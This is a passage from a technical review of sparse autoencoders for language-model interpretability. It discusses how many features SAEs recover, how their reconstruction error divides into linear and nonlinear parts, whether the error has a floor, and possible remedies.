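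Agreement fell as dictionaries became wider, rose with longer training and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues, who used narrower SAEs with such a penalty, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same width. They required only a similar decoder direction, but Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of matching method made little difference in their own SAEs, so width and the type of SAE probably explain more of the gap. Model size alone can't explain the lower figure for Llama 3 8B, because its dictionary was also four times as wide.

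Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, whereas Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover more features and more stable ones. Peng and colleagues found that 26% to 59% of latents were shared between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Both sets of results are consistent with a stable core of latents and a large, variable remainder, but they differ on whether the core's share grows or shrinks with width. The results also come from different kinds of model.

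### The wrong number of active latents

The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues applies only when the sparsity level is suitable. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) varied the sparsity level of an SAE with 50 latents, trained on artificial activations made from 50 features with perpendicular directions. An average of 11 features were active at a time. With 11 active latents, the SAE learned all the features correctly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent mixed features that tended to occur together.

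The training objective causes this mixing. With five latents available for about eleven features, an SAE can reduce its error by adding some of a missing feature's direction to the latents for features that usually occur with it. The trained SAE with five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions, also restricted to five. A researcher who chose the one with the lower error would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, because the SAE subtracts some of one from the latent for the other.

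For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assessed the sparsity level indirectly, using the average similarity between latents' directions. This average should rise when the sparsity level is wrong, because more latents then contain parts of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked near 200 active latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100, including some for much larger models.

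The figure of 200 is approximate. For one layer of Gemma, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range, and with 750 active latents some latents seemed to improve while others got worse. There may be no single correct number for all latents. Still, the result complicates the evidence for composition, because the GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching and meta-SAE experiments had only 35 to 44 active latents. Some of the combinations in them could result from having too few active latents per token, although GPT-2 small is a smaller model and may need fewer than 200. The same concern applies to the scaling law for GPT-4 at 32 active latents, where part of the fall in error could come from latents that mix features increasingly well.

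### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general latents intact as a dictionary grows. They arrange the latents in nested groups, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and the first 16,000. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the training loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

In the example with Lily, suppose the smallest group includes the female-name latent but not the Lily latent. The activation g + s has a squared length of 2. The smallest group leaves an error of 1 if the female-name latent is active and 2 if it stays at zero. A gap in the female-name latent therefore now adds error, and the Lily latent can take the direction s to supply the rest of the activation.

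*HiPACE* (2026) cites a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues in which Matryoshka SAEs performed best at moderate sparsity levels. The design doesn't make a latent count more objective, because researchers choose the group sizes. Matryoshka dictionaries were also less consistent between training runs than the other designs tested on DINOv2. The smallest groups are narrow by design, and narrow dictionaries tend to merge correlated features, a problem known as hedging.

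### What a count of latents can establish

Counting features should be easiest with artificial data, where researchers know the answer. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs recovered the full set of features behind such data, and only a small share of the features had a matching latent, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The 50-feature experiment shows that full recovery is possible when both the width and the sparsity level are right, but nobody knows either number for a real model. Researchers therefore couldn't determine how many features a model has even from a dictionary with no residual.

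Latents that recur across seeds and widths are better candidates for features than the full dictionary. In the Pythia experiment, 42% of the 32,768 latents recurred, or about 14,000 for one layer. The true number of features could be lower, because a split or a combination can recur as reliably as a feature if the training loss favors it every time. It could also be higher, since rare features may be missing from every run.

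Two subject models' feature counts can be compared without knowing either count. If splitting, composition and tiling inflated the number of latents by the same factor in both models, and both dictionaries missed the same share of features, the ratio between their latent counts would equal the ratio between their feature counts. No experiment has shown that the inflation factor and the missed share stay constant as models grow. For example, a larger model might have more hierarchical concepts, and splitting them could add latents without a matching increase in features.

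## What the residual contains

Counting latents doesn't show how much of the residual comes from features missing from the dictionary. Engels and colleagues examined the residual itself for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They call all of the unexplained variance "dark matter", whereas Olah used the term only for features too rare to find. They found that a linear function of the activation often predicts about half of the error, and they attribute much of this half to features the SAE has not learned yet. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the part that a linear function couldn't predict stayed close to 12% of the variance while the dictionaries grew from 16,000 latents to a million. If this part doesn't consist of missing features, wider dictionaries of the same kind may never remove it. That interpretation depends on how the model arranges its features, which nobody can observe directly.

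### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions to a random 150,000 and tested them on the other 97,000. All three models have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so there were at least 30 training examples for each coefficient in an equation, which makes substantial overfitting unlikely.

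One regression predicts the size of the error. It looks for a vector a such that

a · x + constant ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

where the right-hand side is the squared length of the residual. The usual score for such a prediction is R², the share of the target's variance that the regression predicts. Engels and colleagues report values between 70% and 95%, although accuracy was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. For the Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 131,000 latents, they also tried simpler predictors: the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. All of these did significantly worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

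The other regression predicts the error vector itself, using a matrix B:

Bx + constant ≈ x − x̂

This is harder because the regression must predict thousands of numbers for each token instead of one. R², averaged over the coordinates, ranged from 15% to 72%. It fell as dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active.

The matrix does more than correct for reconstructions that are too small. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix only corrected for that, its prediction would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was around 0.5.

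Engels and colleagues call the prediction, Bx plus a constant, the linear error. The nonlinear error is the residual minus the linear error. Nonlinear FVU is the mean squared length of the nonlinear error divided by the variance of the activations, so it is on the same scale as ordinary FVU.

### Why missing features should be predictable

In the earlier invented example, the SAE reconstructed the activation (3, 3, 1, 1) as (3, 3, 0, 0). Suppose the dictionary covers only the first two coordinates and the model has other features in the last two. The residual then always equals the last two coordinates of the activation, so a matrix that copies those coordinates and sets the others to zero predicts the residual exactly on every token, however rare the missing features are. This works because the missing features are perpendicular to the learned ones.

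Errors that come from the SAE's threshold are much harder to predict this way. For example, a latent might have a JumpReLU threshold of 2 for a feature whose strength is 0, 1 or 3. At strength 0 there is nothing to reconstruct, so the error is 0. At strength 1 the latent stays off, so the error is 1. At strength 3 the SAE reproduces the feature, so the error is 0. The error rises and then falls, so a straight line fits it badly. If the three strengths are equally common, the best line predicts only 1/28 of the error's variance, or less than 4%.

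A similar argument explains why the size of the error is predictable. Suppose the residual contains two perpendicular missing features, with a strength of 2 for one and 3 for the other whenever they are present. The vector a = (2, 3) then gives the right answer in every case. If both features are present, the residual is (2, 3), and its dot product with a is 13, which is also its squared length. If only the first is present, both numbers are 4. The match is no longer exact when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the formula that Engels and colleagues derive gives a correlation of about 0.90, or an R² of 82%. (They print 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

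To relate these ideas to real activations, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense part. The dense part could be noise, nonlinear features or anything else that doesn't fit into a few dimensions. The residual then has three ingredients:

residual = missing features + dense part + introduced error

Introduced error is the SAE's error on features it has learned, such as giving a feature the wrong strength or leaving a latent off when it should be active. The regression should recover the missing features and whatever portion of the dense part lies in directions separate from the learned features. Introduced error should mostly end up in the nonlinear part. "Nonlinear" describes how the error depends on the activation, so nonlinear error need not come from nonlinear features in the model.

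Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations with known components. They took reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and passed them through the same SAE again. They removed latents to simulate missing features, added noise to the input to simulate a dense part, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other source of noise (0.10 and 0.14).

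The method failed, however, on activations made from random directions. Engels and colleagues made each activation by adding about 100 vectors from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, and hid some vectors to stand for missing features. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, it rose and then fell as they hid more vectors.

Superposition would produce this pattern, because no matrix can separate the missing features from the learned ones when both are spread evenly over the same dimensions. If the missing features make up a share p of the variance, the best linear prediction leaves p(1 − p) of the variance unexplained. If they make up half the variance, a quarter of the total would look nonlinear, even though every feature is linear.

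Engels and colleagues think random vectors are a poor model of real activations, and their measurements support this view. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total FVU is about 31% at the smallest width and 22% at the largest. If all of this error came from evenly spread missing features, the nonlinear FVU would fall from about 21% to 17%, but the measured value is about 12% at every width. Real features could still overlap enough for some of the missing ones to count as nonlinear error.

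### Three parts of the error in Gemma 2 9B

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope has seven widths between about 16,000 and a million latents. At each width, Engels and colleagues chose the SAE whose average number of active latents was closest to 60. Engels and colleagues fitted the total error with

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317

where n is the width. The nonlinear FVU was nearly the same for all seven SAEs, so they fitted it with a constant, 0.122. They then assumed that both trends continue at larger widths and divided the error into three parts. The nonlinear error is 12.2% of the variance. The fitted floor of 18.6% is higher than this, and the difference of 6.4 percentage points is linear error that would remain at any width. The term that shrinks with n must also be linear, and they attribute it to absent features, those the SAE has yet to learn.

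At 16,384 latents, n^−0.317 is about 0.046, and multiplying by 2.708 gives 0.125. At 1,048,576 latents, the same term is about 0.033. The full breakdown, as percentages of the activations' variance, is:

| Part of the error | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Lasting linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total FVU | 31.1% | 21.9% |

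Widening the dictionary 64-fold removes almost three-quarters of the error from absent features but only about 30% of the total error. The nonlinear share of the error grows from 39% to 56%. By the same fit, halving the remaining error from absent features would require a dictionary about nine times as wide.

In Engels and colleagues' model, the linear error that persists is a dense signal that a matrix can represent but a few latents can't. They suggest giving an SAE a small linear channel alongside its dictionary to carry such signals.

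The label "absent features" is too broad, because it covers all the error that added width removes. In the GPT-2 stitching experiments, some of the gain from a wider dictionary came from latents that split or combined old ones, and this breakdown would count that gain as newly learned features. The boundary between absent features and lasting linear error also depends on the fitted floor, which may not be a true limit.

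### Whether the two parts differ in kind

The regression would divide any error into two parts, so Engels and colleagues looked for other differences between them. They first repeated the size prediction on each part separately, for all 329 SAEs. The squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, as expected if activations are sums of nearly perpendicular features. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains less of this structure. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, though, because if the activation x is a sum of features, the linear error Bx is a sum of the same features with altered directions.

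They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the SAE with 16,000 latents and about 60 active. They chose that SAE because they judged the two parts of its error to be about equal in size, although the fitted curves put the split nearer 61% linear and 39% nonlinear. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error left 54% of it unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. In an automated description test with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 random latents from each SAE, latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

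Both results go in the expected direction, but the differences are small. An SAE could still reconstruct 41% of the nonlinear error, so this part probably also has some sparse structure, even allowing for SAEs' ability to fit some pure noise. The description scores add little evidence, because near-random dictionaries also do well on the same kind of test.

Nonlinear error affects what the model predicts, so an auditor can't dismiss it as noise. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have had a slightly larger effect.

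One possible source of nonlinear error is the encoder, which selects the active latents in a single step and may select poorly suited ones. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for layer 20 but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for suitable latents separately for each activation. They used the same number of latents as the original encoder. They report that total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, while nonlinear FVU barely changed, from 12.2% to 11.7%. Unless gradient pursuit also misses much better combinations, most of the nonlinear error must come from something else, such as the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents. The limit probably contributes, because nonlinear FVU was lower in SAEs with more active latents.

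The stronger encoder also changed the fitted curve, to FVU = 0.136 + 2.342 n^−0.272. Under this fit, absent features account for 16.7% of the variance at 16,384 latents instead of 12.5%, and lasting linear error accounts for 1.9% instead of 6.4%. But the dictionary had not changed, so the same features were absent from it. The estimate of nonlinear error is much more stable than the split between absent features and lasting linear error.

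### Using earlier layers to predict the error

Part of the error at one layer may come from processing at the previous layer. In Gemma 2, the residual stream at layer 20 is the previous layer's residual stream plus the outputs of an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of each of these three components to predict the error at layer 20, and could predict between 6% and 10% of the whole error and between 4% and 14% of its nonlinear part. Circuit graphs treat error nodes as having no inputs, so even these modest predictions could help researchers trace some of the error back to earlier latents.

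The reconstruction x̂ at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. This figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is x − x̂ minus the linear prediction, so it already contains x̂.

*ReSAE* (2026) describes another way to use the connection between layers, in which SAEs learn only the part of an activation that a linear function of an earlier layer can't predict. Fitted linear maps then restore the rest. When the researchers replaced activations at several layers at once, these SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones, despite explaining less variance. Removing what earlier layers supply evidently leaves room in the dictionary for information that later layers use. The result doesn't show whether nonlinear error falls.

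### The same tokens at every width

Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, but the larger ones have a smaller error on each. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. They predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on that token by one fixed number. The predictions were accurate overall, though less so for SAEs that differed more in width. If a wider dictionary's main advantage were its additional rare features, it would instead greatly improve the reconstruction of some tokens and hardly change others.

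A plot of 100 tokens also showed that the linear error shrank as width increased, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly constant. The stable average therefore does not come from improvements on some tokens cancelling deterioration on others. Predictions of a larger SAE's error from a smaller SAE also improved slightly when they used the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error, which reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

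Researchers could use this regularity to estimate which passages a large SAE will reconstruct poorly before they train it. The result is less welcome to auditors, because a wider dictionary still does poorly on mostly the same passages.

Another sparse method reconstructs some of the same tokens poorly. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces a whole attention layer with many sparsely active components. In Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa and ordinary SAEs showed similar trends in FVU across layers. Their error sizes were also positively correlated on about 10,000 tokens in three layers of Pythia-160M. The researchers propose that sparse dictionaries in general are a poor match for some of what the model represents, but note that extremely rare features could produce the same correlation. The comparison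 makes it less likely that a flaw specific to SAE encoders explains all of the shared error.

### Limits and later challenges

The nonlinear error was constant at only two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and only when the number of active latents was held at a similar level. Engels and colleagues examined two other layers in each model and found that nonlinear FVU declined somewhat as dictionaries grew, but they consider the decline uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers. They couldn't run this test on Llama 3.1 because Llama Scope has only two widths and one sparsity level per layer. The evidence for a constant nonlinear error therefore comes from two related models, and the three-part breakdown comes from a single layer.

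Massive activations are unlikely to explain the result. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU for both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Engels and colleagues also dropped the start of each passage, where massive activations often occur.

The choice of text is harder to rule out. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but failed them more often as the test data became less like it. Engels and colleagues tested existing SAEs on the Pile, so a mismatch with the training text may have contributed some of the error. Dorrell also argues that the training objective restricts which features an SAE can leave in its residual. If so, the residual's contents depend on how the dictionary was built as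 well as on the model.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and again found substantial linear error in Gemma Scope. Their medical SAEs had less predictable errors but a higher nonlinear FVU, so nonlinear FVU can't be a fixed property of the model's activations. The medical SAEs' short training may partly explain their higher nonlinear FVU, because poorly trained latents would add introduced error. The experiment also can't confirm that nonlinear error stays constant as width grows, because the target number of active latents rose with width, from 20 to about 650.

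Other studies cast doubt on how Engels and colleagues divide the causes of the error. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued that latents active on a large share of tokens aren't just artifacts of training. Some of these latents come in pairs with opposite directions, which lets an SAE represent both positive and negative values along a single line. An SAE can therefore capture a dense signal that occupies only a few dimensions, using one active latent per dimension. Only dense signals that spread over many dimensions would have to stay in the residual.

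Curved features don't fit neatly into this division either. Shi and colleagues list them among the structures poorly suited to a sparse dictionary, and mention a curved representation of character counts found in a counting task. An SAE that tiles such a curve with narrow latents would leave small errors that depend on position along the curve. These errors could count as introduced error or as part of the dense component, depending on whether one considers the feature learned.

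The model behind the breakdown also assumes that an SAE learns the most common features almost correctly and leaves out the rest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. If SAEs on language models do as badly, most of their latents are mixtures, and a single feature can be partly in the reconstruction and partly in the residual. The regression would still divide the error the same way, but its linear part would no longer measure how many features the dictionary lacks.

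## Whether some error remains at any dictionary size

Most of the error that the widest dictionary left at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B belongs to the fitted floor, the error that the fitted curve predicts would remain at any width. An unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation, so this floor isn't literally irreducible, though researchers often call it that. But part of the error may fall too slowly for any trainable dictionary to remove it, and researchers can't distinguish this from a true limit by measuring a limited range of widths.

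### Unstructured noise

Scaling laws for language models can include a constant term because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong about the next token. Gao and colleagues were surprised that their fits for SAEs also needed a constant term, because an SAE receives the same activation it has to reconstruct.

They don't fully understand why. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error on the less structured components falls more slowly as dictionaries widen. At the extreme, some of the activation could be pure noise. Suppose that at 16,000 latents half the error comes from components that behave like GPT-2 small's activations, with a width exponent of 0.26, and half from noise, with an exponent of 0.04. Widening the dictionary 64-fold would then remove 66% of the error from the structured components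 but only 15% of the error from noise. The error curve would flatten as noise made up a growing share of the remaining error.

"Noise" here means variation without a pattern that a sparse dictionary can exploit. It can't mean randomness in the model, because the model computes essentially the same activation each time it reads the same text. Gao and colleagues inferred this variation from the shape of the curve and did not isolate it in GPT-4. In their test, the error on noise also kept falling, so noise is a better explanation for a bend in the curve than for a limit on how far the error can fall.

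### The covering argument

The error has no strict lower limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary can assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct it with that latent alone. Allowing more active latents can't make the best dictionary worse, because the extra ones can be zero.

The error falls at a rate that depends on D, the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. Halving the typical distance to the nearest latent takes four times as many latents on a flat sheet, where D is 2, and 2^D times as many in D dimensions. Halving the distance divides the squared error by four, so the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/D), where n is the number of latents. The table compares D = 20, which is close to some estimates for layers of Gemma 2, with D = 3,584, the full dimension of activations in Gemma 2 9B.

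| | D = 20 | D = 3,584 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width exponent, 2/D | 0.1 | 0.00056 |
| Error removed by widening 64-fold | 34% | 0.2% |
| Widening needed to halve the error | about 1,000-fold | about 10^539-fold |

At the slower rate, an error of 12.0% at 16,000 latents would fall only to 11.9% at a trillion. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found constant over a 64-fold range of widths could therefore be falling too slowly to detect.

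Error falls most slowly as the dictionary grows when only one latent is active, because several active latents can combine in many ways. The exponent for noise, measured on SAEs with 32 active latents in 768 dimensions, is about 15 times what the formula gives for one active latent. Even at that faster rate, halving the error takes a dictionary more than 30 million times as wide.

Imperfect training doesn't set a strict lower limit on the error either. Gao and colleagues note that with their initialization, an infinitely wide TopK SAE reconstructs optimally before any training, although this has little effect at realistic widths. A dictionary that covers the whole space explains nothing, so the practical question is how much error remains in dictionaries that people can train and interpret.

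### A slow decline that looks like a floor

A decline with an exponent of 0.1 is easy to see by itself, but it can look like a constant when combined with a faster decline. In an invented SAE family, the error at 16,384 latents is 24%. Half of this error falls with an exponent of 0.4, close to the exponents fitted for Gemma 2 2B, and half falls with an exponent of 0.1, as for D = 20, so the true error has no floor. The last column shows the values given by a power law plus a constant, fitted exactly to the true values at 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 latents.

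| Width | True error | Fit with a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 65,536 | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| 262,144 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| 1,048,576 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 billion | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 trillion | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The fitted floor is 4.8%, and the two curves differ by less than 0.05 percentage points everywhere between 16,000 and a million latents. Small differences in how well each SAE was trained would hide a gap of that size. The true error doesn't drop below the fitted floor until about 260 million latents, far more than the widest dictionary in Gemma Scope has.

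### What predicts how each layer scales

Zaher and colleagues looked for the cause of slow scaling in the shape of the activations. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, 312 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of the 9B model. At each layer, they measured the SAEs' errors on 50,000 activations and estimated a width exponent at 50 active latents, using a fit with no error floor. They excluded the 5% of tokens with the highest relative errors and the 5% with the lowest so that a few unusual activations wouldn't dominate the average.

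They then used another 50,000 activations per layer, from different documents, to describe the layer's activation manifold. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They summarized its shape with four measures:

| Measure | How they estimated it |
| --- | --- |
| Intrinsic dimension | Compare each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors |
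| Multi-scale curvature | Fit a flat patch to 30 neighbors and to 200, and compare the shares of variance outside it |
| Tangent variation | Compare the orientations of flat patches fitted around nearby activations |
| Heterogeneity | Measure how much intrinsic dimension varies within a neighborhood |

The first estimate works because the distances to a point's two nearest neighbors become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. On a flat sheet, the second-nearest neighbor is typically 41% farther away than the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% farther.

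Multi-scale curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Error fell more slowly with width in layers with higher curvature. An equation fitted to either model also predicted the other's exponents well, although both models belong to the same family.

Curvature and the exponent both change gradually with depth, so they could match without being directly connected. To test this, Zaher and colleagues divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted the exponents in each block from the other three, leaving out the layers next to the boundary. The table gives the R² of these predictions, which is negative when they are worse than guessing the average. The cubic curve was the best of five predictors that used only depth.

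| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cubic curve in depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature together | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry clearly predicts better than a curve in depth, but it has an advantage because the researchers measured it at the held-out layers, while the curve has to extrapolate to them. They also removed a flexible depth trend from the exponents and tried to predict the remainder from geometry. This failed, and so did the reverse test. Both tests left very little variation to predict, so the failures are weak evidence, but they show that geometry and depth are closely entangled in these models.

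The curvature estimate is also coarse. In a uniform 20-dimensional cloud of 50,000 points, a ball around the center must have about 69% of the cloud's radius to contain 30 points and about 76% to contain 200. The measure would therefore compare two neighborhoods of almost the same size, neither of which is small.

Linear features can also produce high measured curvature. If neighboring activations contain different one-dimensional features, they lie on flat pieces with different orientations, and no single flat patch fits them well. A layer with many rare linear features could therefore look strongly curved, so the correlation in Gemma is compatible with both the rarity explanation and a geometric one.

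### Artificial manifolds

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Each began as a flat surface with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. They left 13 flat and bent each of the others with 256 random cosine waves, whose amplitude set the curvature. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for all of them.

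| Quantity predicted | R², dimension alone | R², curvature alone | R², both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. This helps explain why curvature predicts the exponent so well in Gemma. The exponents there come from fits without a floor, so a large remaining error lowers them.

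The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces with errors below 0.002%, as expected, since a flat surface of up to 16 dimensions needs at most 16 active latents. A curved surface of dimension d needs more. The flat patch that touches it at a point has d directions, and the surface can bend away from the patch in up to d(d + 1)/2 others. The total is at most 27 for six dimensions, which 32 active latents can cover, but it can reach 35 for seven. The figures in the table are therefore based on the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions.

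They go further in an appendix, arguing that if fewer latents are active than this total, curvature leaves some error even when latents become infinitely dense. This conflicts with the covering argument, and a circle is a counterexample. A circle has one dimension, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. With n evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²) of the circle's squared radius, which is 3.3% for 10 latents and 0.03% for 100. The error shrinks toward zero because the gap between a curve and a flat patch depends on the squared distance from the point of contact, and denser latents reduce that distance.

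Zaher and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion. They define the "geometric wall" as error that grows with curvature and shrinks only slowly as width increases, within the range researchers can train, and they leave open whether it persists at infinite width. Their experiment supports this weaker claim for artificial data on single smooth surfaces. Activations in a language model presumably combine many features, most of them absent from any one token, and the experiment's data had no such structure.

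### Floors at six layers

Zaher and colleagues could fit an error floor at only six layers, three in each model, because the other layers have dictionaries at too few widths. In both models, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature also had higher floors. A random ordering of three layers has a one-in-six chance of matching the predicted order, so both models would match by chance one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

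The widest dictionaries have the most influence on a fitted floor, but they are the least reliable. Dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents were trained on four billion tokens, and those with a million were trained on 16 billion. If tokens to convergence grow with width as they do for GPT-4, the widest would have needed about 60 billion. Zaher and colleagues also discarded 19 of 212 data points that didn't follow a smooth decline, mostly at the two largest widths.

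The researchers compared the fit with a floor to three other formulas, including a sum of two power laws with no floor. The fit with a floor scored best at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that weighs accuracy against the number of parameters. But in the invented example, a constant matches a slow power law almost perfectly with one parameter fewer, so a fit with a floor could score best even where no floor exists. To settle the question, the researchers call for dictionaries at every layer that cover at least a tenfold range of widths and are all trained to convergence, though in the invented example even a 64-fold range would not be enough.

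### Features that don't fit a sparse sum

An error that falls slowly could come from features that take up more than one direction, but this isn't true of all of them. Michaud and colleagues write an activation as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

where Sᵢ is a matrix whose columns span the subspace of feature i, and fᵢ is a short vector that gives the feature's position in that subspace. If the matrix has a single column, this is the usual sum of directions. A circular feature has two columns, and four latents are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Features of this kind cost extra active latents but don't have to leave any error.

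Individual concepts seem to have few dimensions. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements from three small models into clusters. The clusters had an average intrinsic dimension between 2.6 and 3.8. These figures are approximate because the researchers first compressed the activations to 50 dimensions with a method that distorts distances. At three dimensions, the covering argument gives an exponent of 0.67, so a dictionary less than three times as wide would halve the error. A concept like this would be unlikely to produce an error floor by itself.

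Curves that wind through many dimensions are harder for an SAE to reconstruct. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one however it bends, but its points may not fit in any low-dimensional flat subspace. If only a few latents can be active on any one input, the SAE needs many narrow latents to cover the whole curve, each accurate only on a short stretch.

Features that don't add make the question harder still. Suppose two features appearing together contribute a component that neither contributes alone. A dictionary of the separate features misses this component, but an extra latent for the pair can supply it. With 1,000 such features there are about 500,000 pairs, many of them rare. The error would fall slowly as the dictionary grew, much as it would if the model had half a million additional rare linear features. We can't tell these two cases apart from a scaling curve alone.

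### Remedies

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Widening the dictionary works for missing linear features and, more slowly, for manifolds of moderate dimension. It barely helps with error that behaves like noise in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

If curvature causes the error floor, more active latents would lower it. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension at the six layers is about 15 to 26. By their count of directions, an SAE would need between 135 and 377 active latents to follow the surface and its bending, but they compared layers using 50. In the GPT-4 fit, however, the floor falls by only about 11% when the number of active latents rises from 32 to 128. That small drop looks more like a result of noise than of curvature in a few dimensions, although the fit covers only one layer and nobody has published that layer's intrinsic dimension.

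When Gao and colleagues raised k, the number of active latents, in a trained SAE, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Training on two sparsity levels at once, k and 4k, prevented this but slightly raised the error at k. More active latents also make every explanation longer, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 2026 results suggest that a moderate increase may improve the latents themselves.

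In theory, a better encoder could find good combinations of features that an SAE's encoder may miss because it doesn't search for them. Shi and colleagues review results on how many dimensions a layer needs before a decoder can recover every possible combination of active features. That number grows almost with the square of the number of active features if the decoder is a single linear map, but only roughly in proportion to it if the decoder searches for the best sparse combination.

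Improving how latents and their values are chosen has reduced the error modestly in tests so far. Gao and colleagues kept the latents an encoder had chosen and recomputed their best values, which noticeably lowered the error. Gradient pursuit, which also reselects the latents, barely changed the nonlinear error in Engels and colleagues' test. In the 2026 comparison on the vision model DINOv2, a design that selects latents one at a time reconstructed about as well as three other designs.

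For dense signals, Engels and colleagues proposed adding a linear channel beside the dictionary, and two methods from 2026 resemble this. Delisle and Tan's bypass carries a single direction around the SAE, which made a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B. ReSAE's linear maps from earlier layers helped preserve the model's predictions but did not help explain more variance. Such a channel works only if the dense signal is concentrated in a few directions. If noise were spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, a channel with 100 dimensions would carry less than 3% of it. The channel would also add 100 unlabeled numbers to the description of every token.

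A dictionary of subspaces follows directly from Michaud and colleagues' formula. Each entry would be a small group of directions that switch on together, so one entry could represent a whole circle. The researcher has to decide how large the groups may be, and with large groups the dictionary approaches the trivial solution of one subspace that contains everything. The dictionary would also help little with a curve that winds through many dimensions, because the subspace would need to include all of them.

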